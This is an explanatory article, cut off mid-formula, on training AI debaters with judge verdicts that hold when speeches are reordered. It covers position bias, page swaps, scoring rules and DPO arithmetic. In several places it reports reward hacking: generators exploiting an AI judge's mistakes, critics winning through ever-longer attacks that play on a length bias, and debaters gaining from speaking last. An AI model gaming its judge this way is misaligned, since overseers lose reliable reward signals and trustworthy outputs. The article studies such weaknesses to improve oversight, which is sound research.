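# Counting only order-consistent verdicts as training signal for AI debate

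## How debate verdicts become training signal, and why order matters

AI debate is a proposed method for training language models, the systems behind chatbots, on questions whose answers a supervisor cannot easily check. Two copies of a model argue for rival answers. A judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model to argue more like the winner. The judge can be a person, but human time is expensive. Recent training experiments use another language model instead, often one weaker than the debaters. A *verdict* is the judge's choice of winner after reading one presentation of a debate.

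AI judges are known to sometimes change their verdict when they see the same speeches in a different order. One proposed remedy is to count a verdict in training only if it stays the same when the speeches are reordered. This takes little more than a second call to the judge, but it also changes which questions the model learns from. The effect of this change is hardest to check for *value questions*, meaning questions about what is good, right or worth choosing, because they have no agreed answer key.

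### The debate game

The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. After training, the model can answer without debating because, if training worked, it has learnt to give answers that would hold up in a debate.

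All of this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. In their example, two debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who could never have listed every pro and con of the two places can still settle that last point.

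The choice of holiday is a matter of taste, but the exchange ends on a checkable fact about passports. Many disputes about values do not end on such a fact. The 2018 paper concedes that one can easily doubt whether debate works for complex moral questions while still believing it works for telling a cat from a dog.

### From verdict to reward

A training algorithm needs a number or a label, and there are two common ways to get one from a verdict. In reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes a *reward*, such as 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The algorithm samples several attempts at the same speech and compares each attempt's reward with a *baseline*, commonly the group's average. It then makes attempts with rewards above the baseline more probable and the others less so.

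Suppose the model writes four versions of a speech, and three win and one loses. The baseline is their average reward, 0.75, so each winner scores 0.25 above it and the loser 0.75 below. If all four had won, every reward would equal the baseline and the model would learn nothing from the group. A reward of 0 therefore trains the model away from a speech whenever other attempts did better, so any rule for unreliable verdicts has to account for the difference between scoring a debate 0 and leaving it out.

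At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*) trained one model to play both a generator, which solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, which attacks the solution. A weaker judge, which training never updates, votes eight times. The generator's reward is its share of the votes and the critic gets the rest, so if the generator wins six votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. When trained without a critic, the generator learnt to exploit the judge's mistakes and its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer.

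The eight votes average out the judge's randomness, but they cannot remove a bias that all eight share. Votes on the same transcript in the same order share any bias that order causes. They also shared a bias toward length. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length.

### From verdict to preference label

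The other route turns verdicts into *preference data*, which are pairs of texts with a label marking the better one. The mathematics uses log-odds. If a judge picks side A with probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 0.75 gives odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.1. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, and 0.25 gives about −1.1. The *logistic function*, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts log-odds back into a probability.

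The *Bradley–Terry model* assumes that every text has a hidden score r, and that the probability of preferring A to B is σ(r_A − r_B). If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 1.1 and A is preferred about 75% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on the difference. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels likely. One can train a separate network, a *reward model*, to produce the scores, and then use them as the reward in reinforcement learning.

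*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip that step. Its method, DPO, scores a text by how much more probable the model in training makes it than a frozen reference copy does. Each update raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected one. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls this objective the foundation of modern preference alignment methods.

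DPO weights each pair by the probability that the current scores give to the opposite label. In the pair above, the scores put A at 75%, so a label for A gets a weight of 0.25, while a more surprising label for B gets 0.75, three times as much. The extra weight is desirable when the surprising label is correct. But if the label for B came only from the order in which the judge read the speeches, DPO gives the larger weight to a mistake.

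*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a variant of DPO to train debaters on questions about short stories that the judge could not read. The method compared two speeches for the same side of the same debate, took the judge's final confidence in that side as the reward for each, and used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference into a graded label. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after debate training. The order in which the judge saw the debaters was randomised, which prevents either side from having a consistent advantage over many debates, though order may still affect any single label.

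### One debate, judged twice

In a hypothetical debate on whether a city should ban private cars from its centre, Debater A argues for the ban, saying that the streets would be quieter and safer, that children could walk to school alone, and that most households in the centre own no car. Debater B argues that the ban would burden people who live at the edge of town and work when no bus runs, and that a city should not make life calmer for some residents by taking time from others. Neither debater saw the other's speech before writing, so the speeches read naturally in either order.

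The judge reads speech A and then speech B, and names A the winner, explaining that safety matters more and that permits could take care of the night workers B mentions. When the judge reads the same speeches in the opposite order, it names B, explaining that A never says who pays. The two verdicts form a *flip* because they name different winners when only the order has changed. If the judge had named A both times, A would have had an *order-consistent verdict*.

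Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the content of the speeches alone gives A log-odds of 0.3, a slight lead. Call this the *content margin*. Suppose also that being shown first adds 0.8 to a side's log-odds, the *order offset*. With A first, A's log-odds are 1.1 and its chance of winning is 75%. With A second, they are −0.5 and the chance is 38%. A judge that picks the likelier side will therefore choose A in the first order and B in the second. If A's content margin were 2 instead of 0.3, the chances would be 94% and 77%, so the judge would choose A in both orders despite having the same bias.

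*Position bias* is a judge's tendency, seen across many debates, to favour a side because of where it appears. A flip in a single debate can happen without this bias, since an undecided judge that answers partly at random will sometimes contradict itself even when the order stays the same.

Position bias used to be severe, but it has shrunk a great deal on ordinary material. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of paired chatbot answers and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt again. The excess was 37 and 21 verdicts in a hundred for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for five general-purpose language models from 2026. A new class of cheap judges, which return a probability without writing any text, did worse. All eight that the team tested had a position bias, and the largest excess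 was 24.

The order of arguments can change the verdict when two advocates argue a hard question. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had language models argue both sides of 15 legal disputes on which appeal judges had split, then asked 20 model set-ups to decide. Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the set-up. Some model judges favoured the party shown first and others the party shown second. GPT-5.1, at its medium reasoning setting, favoured neither position but still changed its answer in 17% of trials. Some of those changes may reflect inconsistency between runs rather than the order. With no arguments to read, the same model departed from its usual answer in 7% of runs, which alone could make up to 13% of paired runs disagree.

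Presentation sways human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read an AI debate about a detective story and picked the culprit. Rewriting one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for instance with padding or jargon, moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. The study kept the speaking order fixed within each story, so it does not show how often people change their verdict when the order is reversed.

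### The proposal and its price

Chatbot evaluators have long checked verdicts in both orders. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave three language-model judges pairs of deliberately similar answers. GPT-4 was the most consistent, giving the same verdict after the answers were swapped in 65% of cases, compared with 24% for Claude-v1. As a conservative fix, they proposed judging each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer won both times. Conflicting verdicts could be recorded as a tie. They used this check to rank chatbots, and the proposal for debate applies it to training. A debater would earn its reward, or a preference label would enter the data, only if the verdict was the same in both orders.

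Counting only order-consistent verdicts leaves fewer training labels that presentation order decided. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs with a known better answer. Their verdicts matched the reference on 60–69% of the pairs where the verdict did not flip with order, and on 47–51% of the pairs where it did. The second range is about what random guessing between two options would give. A model learns almost nothing from such labels, and the DPO weights can make the wrong ones harmful.

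A rule that keeps only order-consistent verdicts would tend to discard close debates, such as the one on the car ban, and keep those in which one side is plainly stronger. Verdicts flip more often when the two sides are close, as the car-ban numbers suggest and as Lukassen and colleagues found for their cheap judges. Across most of their tests, irrelevant changes to the prompt reversed 30% of the verdicts that the judge had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) also links a judge's inconsistency to how far apart the two texts are.

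Some of the discarded verdicts will also have been correct. *Judging the Judges* (2026) applied the 2023 check, with flips scored as ties, to several current models. On an ordinary benchmark, the check brought one judge 4.7 points closer to human preferences. On pairs designed to mislead, it lowered every judge's score by 3 to 13 points because it discarded correct verdicts in clear-cut cases.

Researchers could measure that loss because their benchmarks came with reference answers. A developer who trains debaters on mathematics can do the same by checking the dropped cases against known answers and counting how many verdicts were wrong. The car ban question has no reference answer. The developer can't tell from the two verdicts whether the judge read carelessly and most people, on reflection, would side with A, or whether the considerations really are balanced. If they are balanced, the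 flip was accurate information, and the rule discarded it.

Most experiments on debate as a source of reward have used tasks with answer keys. Arnesen and colleagues used reading comprehension. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics, although they name subjective value judgments among the tasks for which debate is most needed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate as a way to produce reward labels for code and logic puzzles, and left open whether their findings transfer to fuzzier subjects. No one appears to have published an experiment that trained debaters on value questions with a reward that requires the same winner in both orders. Arguments about how such training would go have to rely on these related results and on simple models like the one with the two invented numbers.

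## What can be reordered in a debate

The car-ban speeches work in either order because each debater wrote without seeing the other's speech. In many debates, including the original 2018 game, debaters take turns, so each statement can answer the one before it, and a reply makes little sense to a judge who hasn't yet read what it replies to. A rule that counts only order-consistent verdicts needs debates in which the speeches can be reordered without changing anything else.

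Papers on debate use words like "swap" and "flip" for three different operations, and only one of them meets that condition.

### Page swaps, reruns and exchanged positions

In a *page swap*, the judge reads the same speeches, word for word, but with B's before A's. If the winner changes, the cause is either the judge's position bias or its inconsistency between runs. The swap requires only one more call to the judge.

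A *rerun* keeps the question, the debaters and their positions, but starts the debate again with the other side speaking first. In the car-ban debate, B would open with its point about people who work when no buses run. A, having read that, might propose permits straight away, which it never did in the original. The second transcript therefore contains different arguments. If the winner changes, the reason may be the judge's position bias, the advantage of replying to a known speech, or ordinary variation in what a model writes, and the developer can't tell which from the two verdicts. The developer also has to generate a whole new debate.

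In an *exchange of positions*, the debaters switch sides, so the one who defended the ban now attacks it. This also requires a new debate. If the ban wins both times, this suggests that it was easier to defend or that the judge favoured it. If the same debater wins both times, it is probably the better arguer. When two copies of one model debate each other, as in most debate training, a developer learns very little from the exchange, because the copies are interchangeable and the new debate is just another sample of the same debate.

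Only a page swap can produce a flip in the strict sense. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a page swap to offset position bias, having model judges read each debate twice with the debaters' order swapped. They also had the debaters exchange answers and averaged the results, because some answers are easier to defend than others and a debater shouldn't get credit for an easy one.

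If the judge's prompt always calls the first speaker "A" and the second "B", swapping the speeches on the page also swaps their labels. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, found that GPT-3.5 preferred the label B to the label A, and also preferred whichever side the prompt listed second when it asked for the winner. That model is long out of date, but the problem can arise with any judge. A clean test keeps each label attached to its speech, or tries both labellings, which doubles the number of judgments.

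### Which protocols allow a page swap

In a *simultaneous* debate, each debater can see the earlier rounds when writing a speech, but not the opponent's speech for the current round. The rounds have to stay in order in the transcript, but either speech can come first within a round.

Arnesen and colleagues used this format with two rounds. Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The judge saw the debaters in random order, but the error in a single training label could still be large, because a label compares just two speeches and the formula multiplies the gap between their rewards by 7. With the invented numbers from the car-ban debate, side A earns 0.75 when the judge reads it first and 0.38 when the judge reads it second. If the judge read two equally good speeches for A, one in each position, the label would favour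 the one in first position with a probability of 93%. That figure is calculated from the invented numbers, not measured by the team. Showing both speeches in the same position would remove this error without extra work.

To compare trained models, the same team had each pair debate every question twice, switching sides in between. A model won if the judge's average confidence in it was above 50%. This shows which model argues better, but not whether either verdict would have held if the two debaters' arguments had swapped places on the page.

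In a *sequential* debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's new speech before replying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran sequential and simultaneous debates on moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. For the simultaneous debates, they swapped the order in which the speeches appeared. Doing the same to a sequential debate would have made it incoherent, so they reran those debates with the other model opening, which they call a pseudo-swap.

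Rerunning the debate with the speaking order swapped can't serve the same purpose in training. Suppose the algorithm has sampled four versions of B's reply to A's opening and needs a reward for each. If B opens instead, B has no speech to reply to, so none of the four versions appears in the new debate. The second verdict then reflects B's general ability to win the argument as opener and doesn't show which of the four replies was best. Rewarding a debater for winning both as opener and as responder may be a sensible aim, but it is a different rule from requiring order-consistent verdicts.

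Proposer–critic formats have no symmetric swap. In the 2026 training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the generator always wrote a solution first and the critic always attacked it second. In a longer version, the generator then wrote a rebuttal. A critique is close to meaningless if the judge hasn't read the solution yet, and letting the critic go first with its own solution would start a debate about a different answer. The team averaged eight votes, but all eight came from the same speaking order, so any tendency of the judge to side with the last speaker stayed in the reward. This matters once critics learn to exploit speaking last. In the longer version the generator speaks last instead, but there is also an extra speech, so comparing the two versions wouldn't isolate the effect of speaking last.

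### What speaking order does to model judges

The most direct evidence on value questions is a 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues. They began with 300 subjective questions and kept the 145 on which four language models each held a stable view when the wording changed. Each pair of models then debated these questions, with three speeches of up to about 200 words per side, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. In the sequential format, each of the six pairings produced 290 debates because each model opened once on every question. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of these, and chance would seldom push the count much above 160. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain.

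The exception was GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where GPT-o3 won 76% of the debates. That fits the simple model with a content margin and an order offset, since a much stronger side wins whether it goes first or second, so each position wins about half the time.

However, some of the second speaker's advantage may have nothing to do with order, because the opener also chose which position to defend and left the other to the second speaker. Before choosing, the opener read a description of the judge as someone likely to disagree with the opener's own view, and models often switched to the side that this judge would favour. The real judge never received this persona. It had fairly settled views of its own, and on average it picked the same position in 86% of the sequential debates on a given question. Openers may therefore have often left their opponents the position that the real judge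 favoured. Each model spoke first in some debates and second in others, but this doesn't separate the effect of speaking second from the effect of holding the position that the opener turned down. A cleaner design would assign the positions at random.

The 2024 study by Liu and colleagues found a similar result when GPT-3.5 judged debates that people had held on a public website. In the sample, each side spoke last equally often and won the audience's vote equally often. GPT-3.5 picked the side in favour of the motion in 61% of debates when that side spoke last, but in only 33% when the side against did. The prompt always listed the two sides in the same order, so this preference for the last speaker was separate from the preference for the side listed second.

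Speaking first can be the better position when the agents cooperate. In *When Order Matters* (2026), one strong model and two weaker ones took turns discussing a question, and the majority of their final answers decided the result, with no outside judge. The strong model influenced the answer more, and the group was more accurate, when the strong model spoke first rather than last. Later speakers in such a group can adopt what they have heard, whereas a debater's role is to attack it. It would be a mistake to apply an order offset measured in one protocol to another, since even its sign may change.

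Swapping the answers' positions on the page often has little effect on judges' average accuracy, but it could still change many individual verdicts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that showing judges the answers in both orders had little effect on their accuracy. If being first helps the correct side in half the debates and the wrong side in the other half, the gains and losses largely cancel, but some of the verdicts used in training are still wrong.

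### Human judges and the second reading

In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues (2026), human judges picked the true culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing that person spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the debates without manipulated speeches, 75% against 32%, though only 72 people judged those.

The comparison between 63% and 41% mixes the effect of speaking order with differences between stories, though the paper attributes the gap to a large first-speaker advantage. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The first speaker accused the culprit in two of them and an innocent suspect in the other two, and the stories were not equally hard. Among the participants who explained their choice, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the two stories where the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% on the other two. Those last two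 share a speaking order but still differ by 22 points, as much as the gap attributed to order.

The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but it calculates this using people as the sample, without accounting for differences between stories. Suppose order had no effect and the stories varied in difficulty. If the two stories that opened with the true side had been chosen at random, they would have been the two easiest one time in six.

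The same paper gives some evidence that the effect may nonetheless be real. Six language models judged the same debates while the team was selecting its material. On the four unmanipulated debates, the models chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts, while people did so in 51 of 72. So the first speakers' cases were not strong enough to persuade every kind of judge. This evidence is weak because the models may have been biased towards the second speaker. Settling the matter would require rerunning the debate on each story with the other side opening. The existing speeches can't just be reordered, because the rebuttals answer earlier speeches.

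Swapping the order of the speeches on the page wouldn't solve the problem for a human judge, even if the speeches were simultaneous. A language model starts each call with no memory of the last one, so its first reading can't influence its second. A person who has read the car-ban debate remembers the arguments and having sided with A. Given the same speeches in reverse order, that person may repeat the verdict to be consistent, or because a second reading adds nothing new. The check would then find more order-consistent verdicts than two independent readings would produce. Khan and colleagues treated this as a fixed constraint and gave their human judges new questions in every experiment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each of the 507 participants judged only one debate, so that one debate couldn't influence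 the next.

The obvious substitute is to give each order to a different person, but people disagree with each other anyway, and this swamps the effect of order. Let p₁ be the share of people who would pick A when A comes first, and p₂ the share who would pick A when A comes second. Two people who read the debate in the same order disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the share for that order. Two people who read it in opposite orders disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). The opposite-order rate exceeds the average same-order rate by only (p₁ − p₂)².

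With the car-ban figures of 75% and 38%, opposite-order pairs disagree 56% of the time and same-order pairs 42%, so even an order effect this large explains only 14 of the 56 points. If the shares were 65% and 55%, disagreement would rise only from 47.5% in same-order pairs to 48.5% in opposite-order pairs. These disagreement rates are calculated on the assumption that the two people judge independently, and nobody appears to have measured them on AI debates. They imply that if one person judged each order, a rule that drops debates with conflicting verdicts would mostly discard debates on which people differ whatever the order. On a value question, that difference of opinion may be what a developer wanted to learn about.

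Verdicts become more reliable as more people judge, but only slowly. Khan and colleagues collected four to eight human judgements per question for each protocol, and pooling them raised accuracy in debates from 88% to as much as 98%. One could pool the judgements within each order and compare the two majorities. But with eight people per order and evenly split opinion, the difference between the orders in the share favouring one side has a standard error of about 25 percentage points, so even the 37-point gap in the car-ban example would be hard to tell from chance.

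### Counting the cost

Let D be the cost of generating a debate and J the cost of judging it once. Judging k orders costs D + kJ with page swaps, because the debaters write the speeches only once, and k(D + J) with reruns. Two debaters write six speeches over three rounds, often using a stronger and more expensive model than the judge, so adding a second order raises the cost modestly with a page swap but doubles it with a rerun. If the developer also averages eight votes per order, as Kenton and colleagues did for their single order, two orders take sixteen votes.

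Combining operations multiplies the number of arrangements. For their simultaneous debates, Carro and colleagues (2025) used six pairings of models and two ways to assign the positions, which made 12 debates per question. Showing each debate in two display orders gave 24 verdicts. The sequential format also took 12 debates per question but yielded only 12 verdicts, because the display order could not be swapped. In principle, a debate with several rounds allows more arrangements. Swapping each of three rounds independently gives 2³ = 8, although the natural choice is to swap all the rounds together, which gives two.

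The number of possible orders grows much faster with the number of answers being debated. A question such as how a city should divide its street space may have four or five serious answers, and m answers can appear in m! orders (m factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to m).

| Positions | All orders | Rotations only | Every pair, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
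| 4 | 24 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 20 |

With three debaters, running every speaking order is still manageable. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) ran all six orders for a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. It reran the debate for each order, and the agents heard each other. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the order shifted the attitudes the agents expressed, mainly in the opening statements and first rounds. All three agents leaned further right when the Republican opened and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened. The study then used a single order, with the neutral agent first, for its main experiments.

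With more than three positions, a developer would probably need a shortcut to avoid testing every order. Rotations (ABC, BCA, CAB) put every position in every slot once, but they mostly preserve who follows whom, so they would miss an advantage that comes from following a weak speech. Judging the positions in pairs keeps each transcript short, but the verdicts may form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, leaving no overall winner even if every verdict is order-consistent.

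Testing more orders also leaves fewer consistent verdicts. Suppose a judge has a 90% chance of naming a particular position in each order, independently of the others. It will name that position in every order 81% of the time with two orders, 53% with six, and 8% with 24.

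## Four ways to score a pair of verdicts

A page swap gives the developer two verdicts on one debate, but the training algorithm needs a single result. If both verdicts name A, any sensible rule scores the debate as a win for A. The rules differ in how they score a flip, where the two verdicts name different winners.

The *drop rule* removes flipped debates from the training data. The *tie rule* keeps them and scores each one as a draw. The *both-orders reward* gives a debater 1 if it wins in both orders and 0 otherwise, so both sides get 0 when the verdict flips. The *averaging rule* averages each side's results over the two orders. Each table cell lists A's score, then B's.

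| Rule | A wins both | Flip | B wins both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop rule | 1, 0 | removed | 0, 1 |
| Tie rule | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |
| Both-orders reward | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Averaging rule | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |

The both-orders reward has a precedent in judge training. *J1* (2025) trained a language model to compare two answers and rewarded it only for picking the correct one in both orders, and *MJ1* (2026) extended the idea to judges that also handle images. That reward requires an answer key, but a debater can be rewarded for winning in both orders without one, so the debater's version can apply to value questions.

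Suppose that during reinforcement learning the model writes four versions of A's speech against the same opposing speech. Two win in both orders, one gets a verdict that flips with the order, and one loses in both. Under the tie rule the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the baseline is 0.625, so the flipped speech scores 0.125 below the baseline and the losing speech 0.625 below it. Under the both-orders reward the baseline is 0.5, and the flipped speech scores 0.5 below it, the same as the losing speech. The drop rule removes the flipped speech from the group, so the model learns nothing from it.

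### When a tie equals an average

With two orders and a judge that only names a winner, the tie rule and the averaging rule give every debate the same score. If a verdict for A counts as +1 and a verdict for B as −1, two wins for A average to +1, two wins for B average to −1, and a flip averages to 0, the score for a draw. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used the same arithmetic to compare judges in *Who Judges Matters*. They coded verdicts as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the two orders, so a flip scored 0.5.

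A flip adds zero to the total, but dropping it changes the average because fewer debates are counted. Suppose A wins three debates in both orders, B wins one in both orders, and six flip. A's average score is (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2 over all ten debates and (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 over the four that remain after flips are dropped. Awuni and colleagues found a similar increase when they measured how much judges favour answers from their own model family. The effect was 0.067 with flips scored as draws and 0.211 on order-consistent pairs alone. They don't treat the larger figure as a corrected estimate, because dropping flips also changed which judges supplied the data.

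Ties and averages also give different scores when the judge gives a graded confidence. In the car-ban debate, side A's chances were 75% and 38%. Their mean is about 0.57, but the tie rule records 0.5 and discards A's slight lead. There is some evidence that gradations are worth keeping. Arnesen and colleagues tried three ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward. Debaters trained on its logarithm or its log-odds won 67% and 71% of their debates, respectively, against a model trained with ordinary DPO, which uses only the direction of each preference. Using the confidence itself worked slightly better than either.

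With more than two orders, a tie rule that requires unanimity discards more information than averaging does. If A wins in five orders out of six, its average is 0.83, but the tie rule gives it 0.5. Scoring methods can also differ when judges may declare a draw. If a judge declares a draw in one order and picks A in the other, A's average is 0.75. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that judge image edits, describes a strict rule that discards such a pair and a lenient one that counts it as a win for A.

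The both-orders reward differs from averaging because it scores each side separately. When the verdict flips, both sides get 0, so their rewards no longer add up to a constant and the game is no longer zero-sum. This also changes what a debater gains by forcing a flip. Subtracting B's reward from A's gives +1, 0 and −1 for the three outcomes, so a developer who trained each side on that difference would be using the averaging rule again.

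### A judge with a margin and an offset

A general model based on the car-ban numbers shows how the rules affect the training signal. Let q be A's content margin and b the order offset, both in log-odds. A wins with probability σ(q + b) when it comes first and σ(q − b) when it comes second. Assume the judge's two verdicts are independent draws with these probabilities. The results below are derived from this model, not from experiments.

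Under the drop rule, a debate stays in the data if A wins twice or B wins twice. A wins twice with probability σ(q + b) × σ(q − b). B's chance in each order is one minus A's, and 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), so B wins twice with probability σ(−q − b) × σ(−q + b). Since σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, the odds that a kept debate went to A are

e^(q + b) × e^(q − b) = e^(2q).

A therefore wins a kept debate with probability σ(2q). The order offset cancels, but the log-odds double because two independent verdicts for the same side are twice as much evidence as one. Under the drop rule, the pair still counts as a single verdict.

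Take q = 0.4, a modest lead for A, and b = 2, a strong preference for whichever side comes first.

| Quantity | Value for A |
|---|---|
| Chance of winning when first | 0.917 |
| Chance of winning when second | 0.168 |
| Mean score under averaging or the tie rule | 0.542 |
| Chance of winning a kept debate under the drop rule | 0.690 |
| Chance of winning with no order offset, σ(q) | 0.599 |

Averaging understates A's lead because a large offset pushes both probabilities towards the extremes, where content changes them less. The drop rule overstates the lead, so a reward model or DPO run that fitted the kept labels perfectly would learn a margin of 0.8 instead of 0.4.

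An offset of 2 is large but has been seen. Without an offset, independent verdicts would flip with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. Awuni and colleagues found higher rates, with verdicts flipping on 55.4% of pairs across four families of older open models and on 78.8% when Gemma 2 was the judge. They calculate that a judge influenced only by position would flip as often as Gemma 2 if it picked the first answer 88% of the time, which means an offset of about 2 in the model used here.

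The general-purpose models from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested are much steadier. If every pair were evenly balanced, their excess of at most 6 changed verdicts in a hundred would correspond to an offset of at most about 0.5. With q = 0.4 and b = 0.5, averaging gives A 0.593, close to the order-free 0.599, while the drop rule still gives 0.690. A steadier judge therefore makes averaging more accurate but doesn't remove the drop rule's doubling of the log-odds, which needs a separate correction.

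Requiring agreement over more orders makes the exaggeration worse. If a rule keeps a debate only when all k verdicts agree, the odds from each verdict are multiplied together. If the orders are balanced, so that the offsets add up to zero, A's share of the kept debates is σ(kq). With q = 0.4, A wins 83% of the debates kept under a four-verdict rule and 92% of those kept under a six-verdict rule. The 92% is as far from the order-free 60% as A's win rate under a single verdict with A in first place.

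### How strongly each side is pushed to improve

The rules also differ in how much a debater gains from a slightly better speech. This is the *gradient*, which here means the rate at which a side's expected reward rises with its own content margin.

Write p₁ and p₂ for a side's chances of winning when it comes first and second. Raising the margin slightly raises each chance at the rate p(1 − p). Under averaging, the expected reward is (p₁ + p₂)/2, so the gradient is

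½[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)].

The both-orders reward has the expected value p₁p₂, and the product rule gives the gradient

p₁p₂(2 − p₁ − p₂).

Suppose the judge has no offset and one side leads by a margin of 2, so that side wins 88% of verdicts and its opponent wins 12%.

| Rule | Side with the easier case | Side with the harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging or tie rule | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Both-orders reward | 0.185 | 0.025 |

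Averaging gives both sides the same gradient, while the both-orders reward gives the leading side a gradient more than seven times as large as the trailing side's. The two gradients add up to 0.21 under either reward in this example, and the totals match for any margin and offset. The both-orders reward therefore shifts incentive from the side with the harder case to the side with the easier one. With no offset, the ratio between the gradients is e^q, where q is the leader's margin, so the imbalance grows with the margin.

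This happens because a trailing speech that improves enough to win one order still gets no reward unless it also wins the other. At this margin, it wins both about once in 70 attempts. If the algorithm samples four such speeches, all four get a reward of 0 in about 94% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Under averaging, the rewards differ in 64% of groups, so the algorithm can compare the speeches.

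Over many updates, this would tend to give the model much more practice at defending positions the judge already finds easy to accept than at defending others. That weakens debate as a test, because the judge needs the best available case for each side. The imbalance may be milder in practice, because one model usually plays both sides and skills learnt on one may carry over to the other. Some algorithms also divide each group's scores by the spread of its rewards, which amplifies rare successes. In large groups, this would reduce the ratio from about 7.4 to 2.1.

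The drop rule treats the sides equally but gives both a weak gradient when a debate is lopsided. If the baseline is the average of the kept attempts, each side's gradient at this margin is about 0.028, because nearly all kept verdicts already go to the leader and so provide little training signal.

### Ties in preference training

DPO was designed for pairs with a clear winner, but it can also take a label of ½. This amounts to training on the pair twice, once with each label, each time at half the usual weight. In the earlier pair, a label for A has a weight of 0.25 and a label for B has a weight of 0.75, so halving both leaves a net weight of 0.25 towards B. The net weight falls to zero once the model favors neither text.

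Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this property to train models not to rely on irrelevant features such as length. They add pairs that are equally good but differ in the irrelevant feature, and select the ties on which the model has the strongest preference, since those have the largest pull. In their tests, selected ties reduced the reliance about as much as a larger number chosen at random. They construct their ties to have nearly equal content, but a pair whose verdicts flip may not be nearly equal. In the worked example, A leads by 0.4 and the verdicts still flip 78% of the time, so scoring every flip as ½ pulls the learnt margin down to 0.17.

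Developers have often discarded ties. According to *TODO* (2024), ties made up 17% of one widely used preference dataset and 29% of a collection of human votes on chatbot answers. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of discarding them. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence, then took the best and worst as a clear pair and the two closest in quality as a tied pair. Ordinary DPO performed worse when the tied pairs were included, but it could not represent a tie, so the marginally better translation was treated as a full winner.

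The team then replaced the Bradley–Terry formula with two older models that give ties a probability of their own. In the *Rao–Kupper model*, a judge names a winner only if the difference it perceives exceeds a threshold α. If d is A's score minus B's, A wins with probability σ(d − α), B wins with probability σ(−d − α), and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. In the *Davidson model*, the probabilities of a win for A, a tie and a win for B stand in the ratio

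e^d : 2νe^(d/2) : 1,

where ν sets how common ties are. With either formula, a win pushes the margin up and a tie pushes it towards zero. Adding tied pairs no longer hurt performance, and the trained models stayed closer to the reference copy.

The same experiments give a reason to worry about the drop rule. Models trained only on clear pairs gave most tied pairs a preference probability near 0 or 1. So a model trained without close cases doesn't learn that they are close, and may end up with strong preferences that no label supported. The tied pairs in that study were close by a quality metric, so the result applies most directly to flips that come from evenly matched speeches.

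The Davidson model also fits the two-order check exactly. In the model with q and b, a double win for A, a flip and a double win for B have probabilities in the ratio

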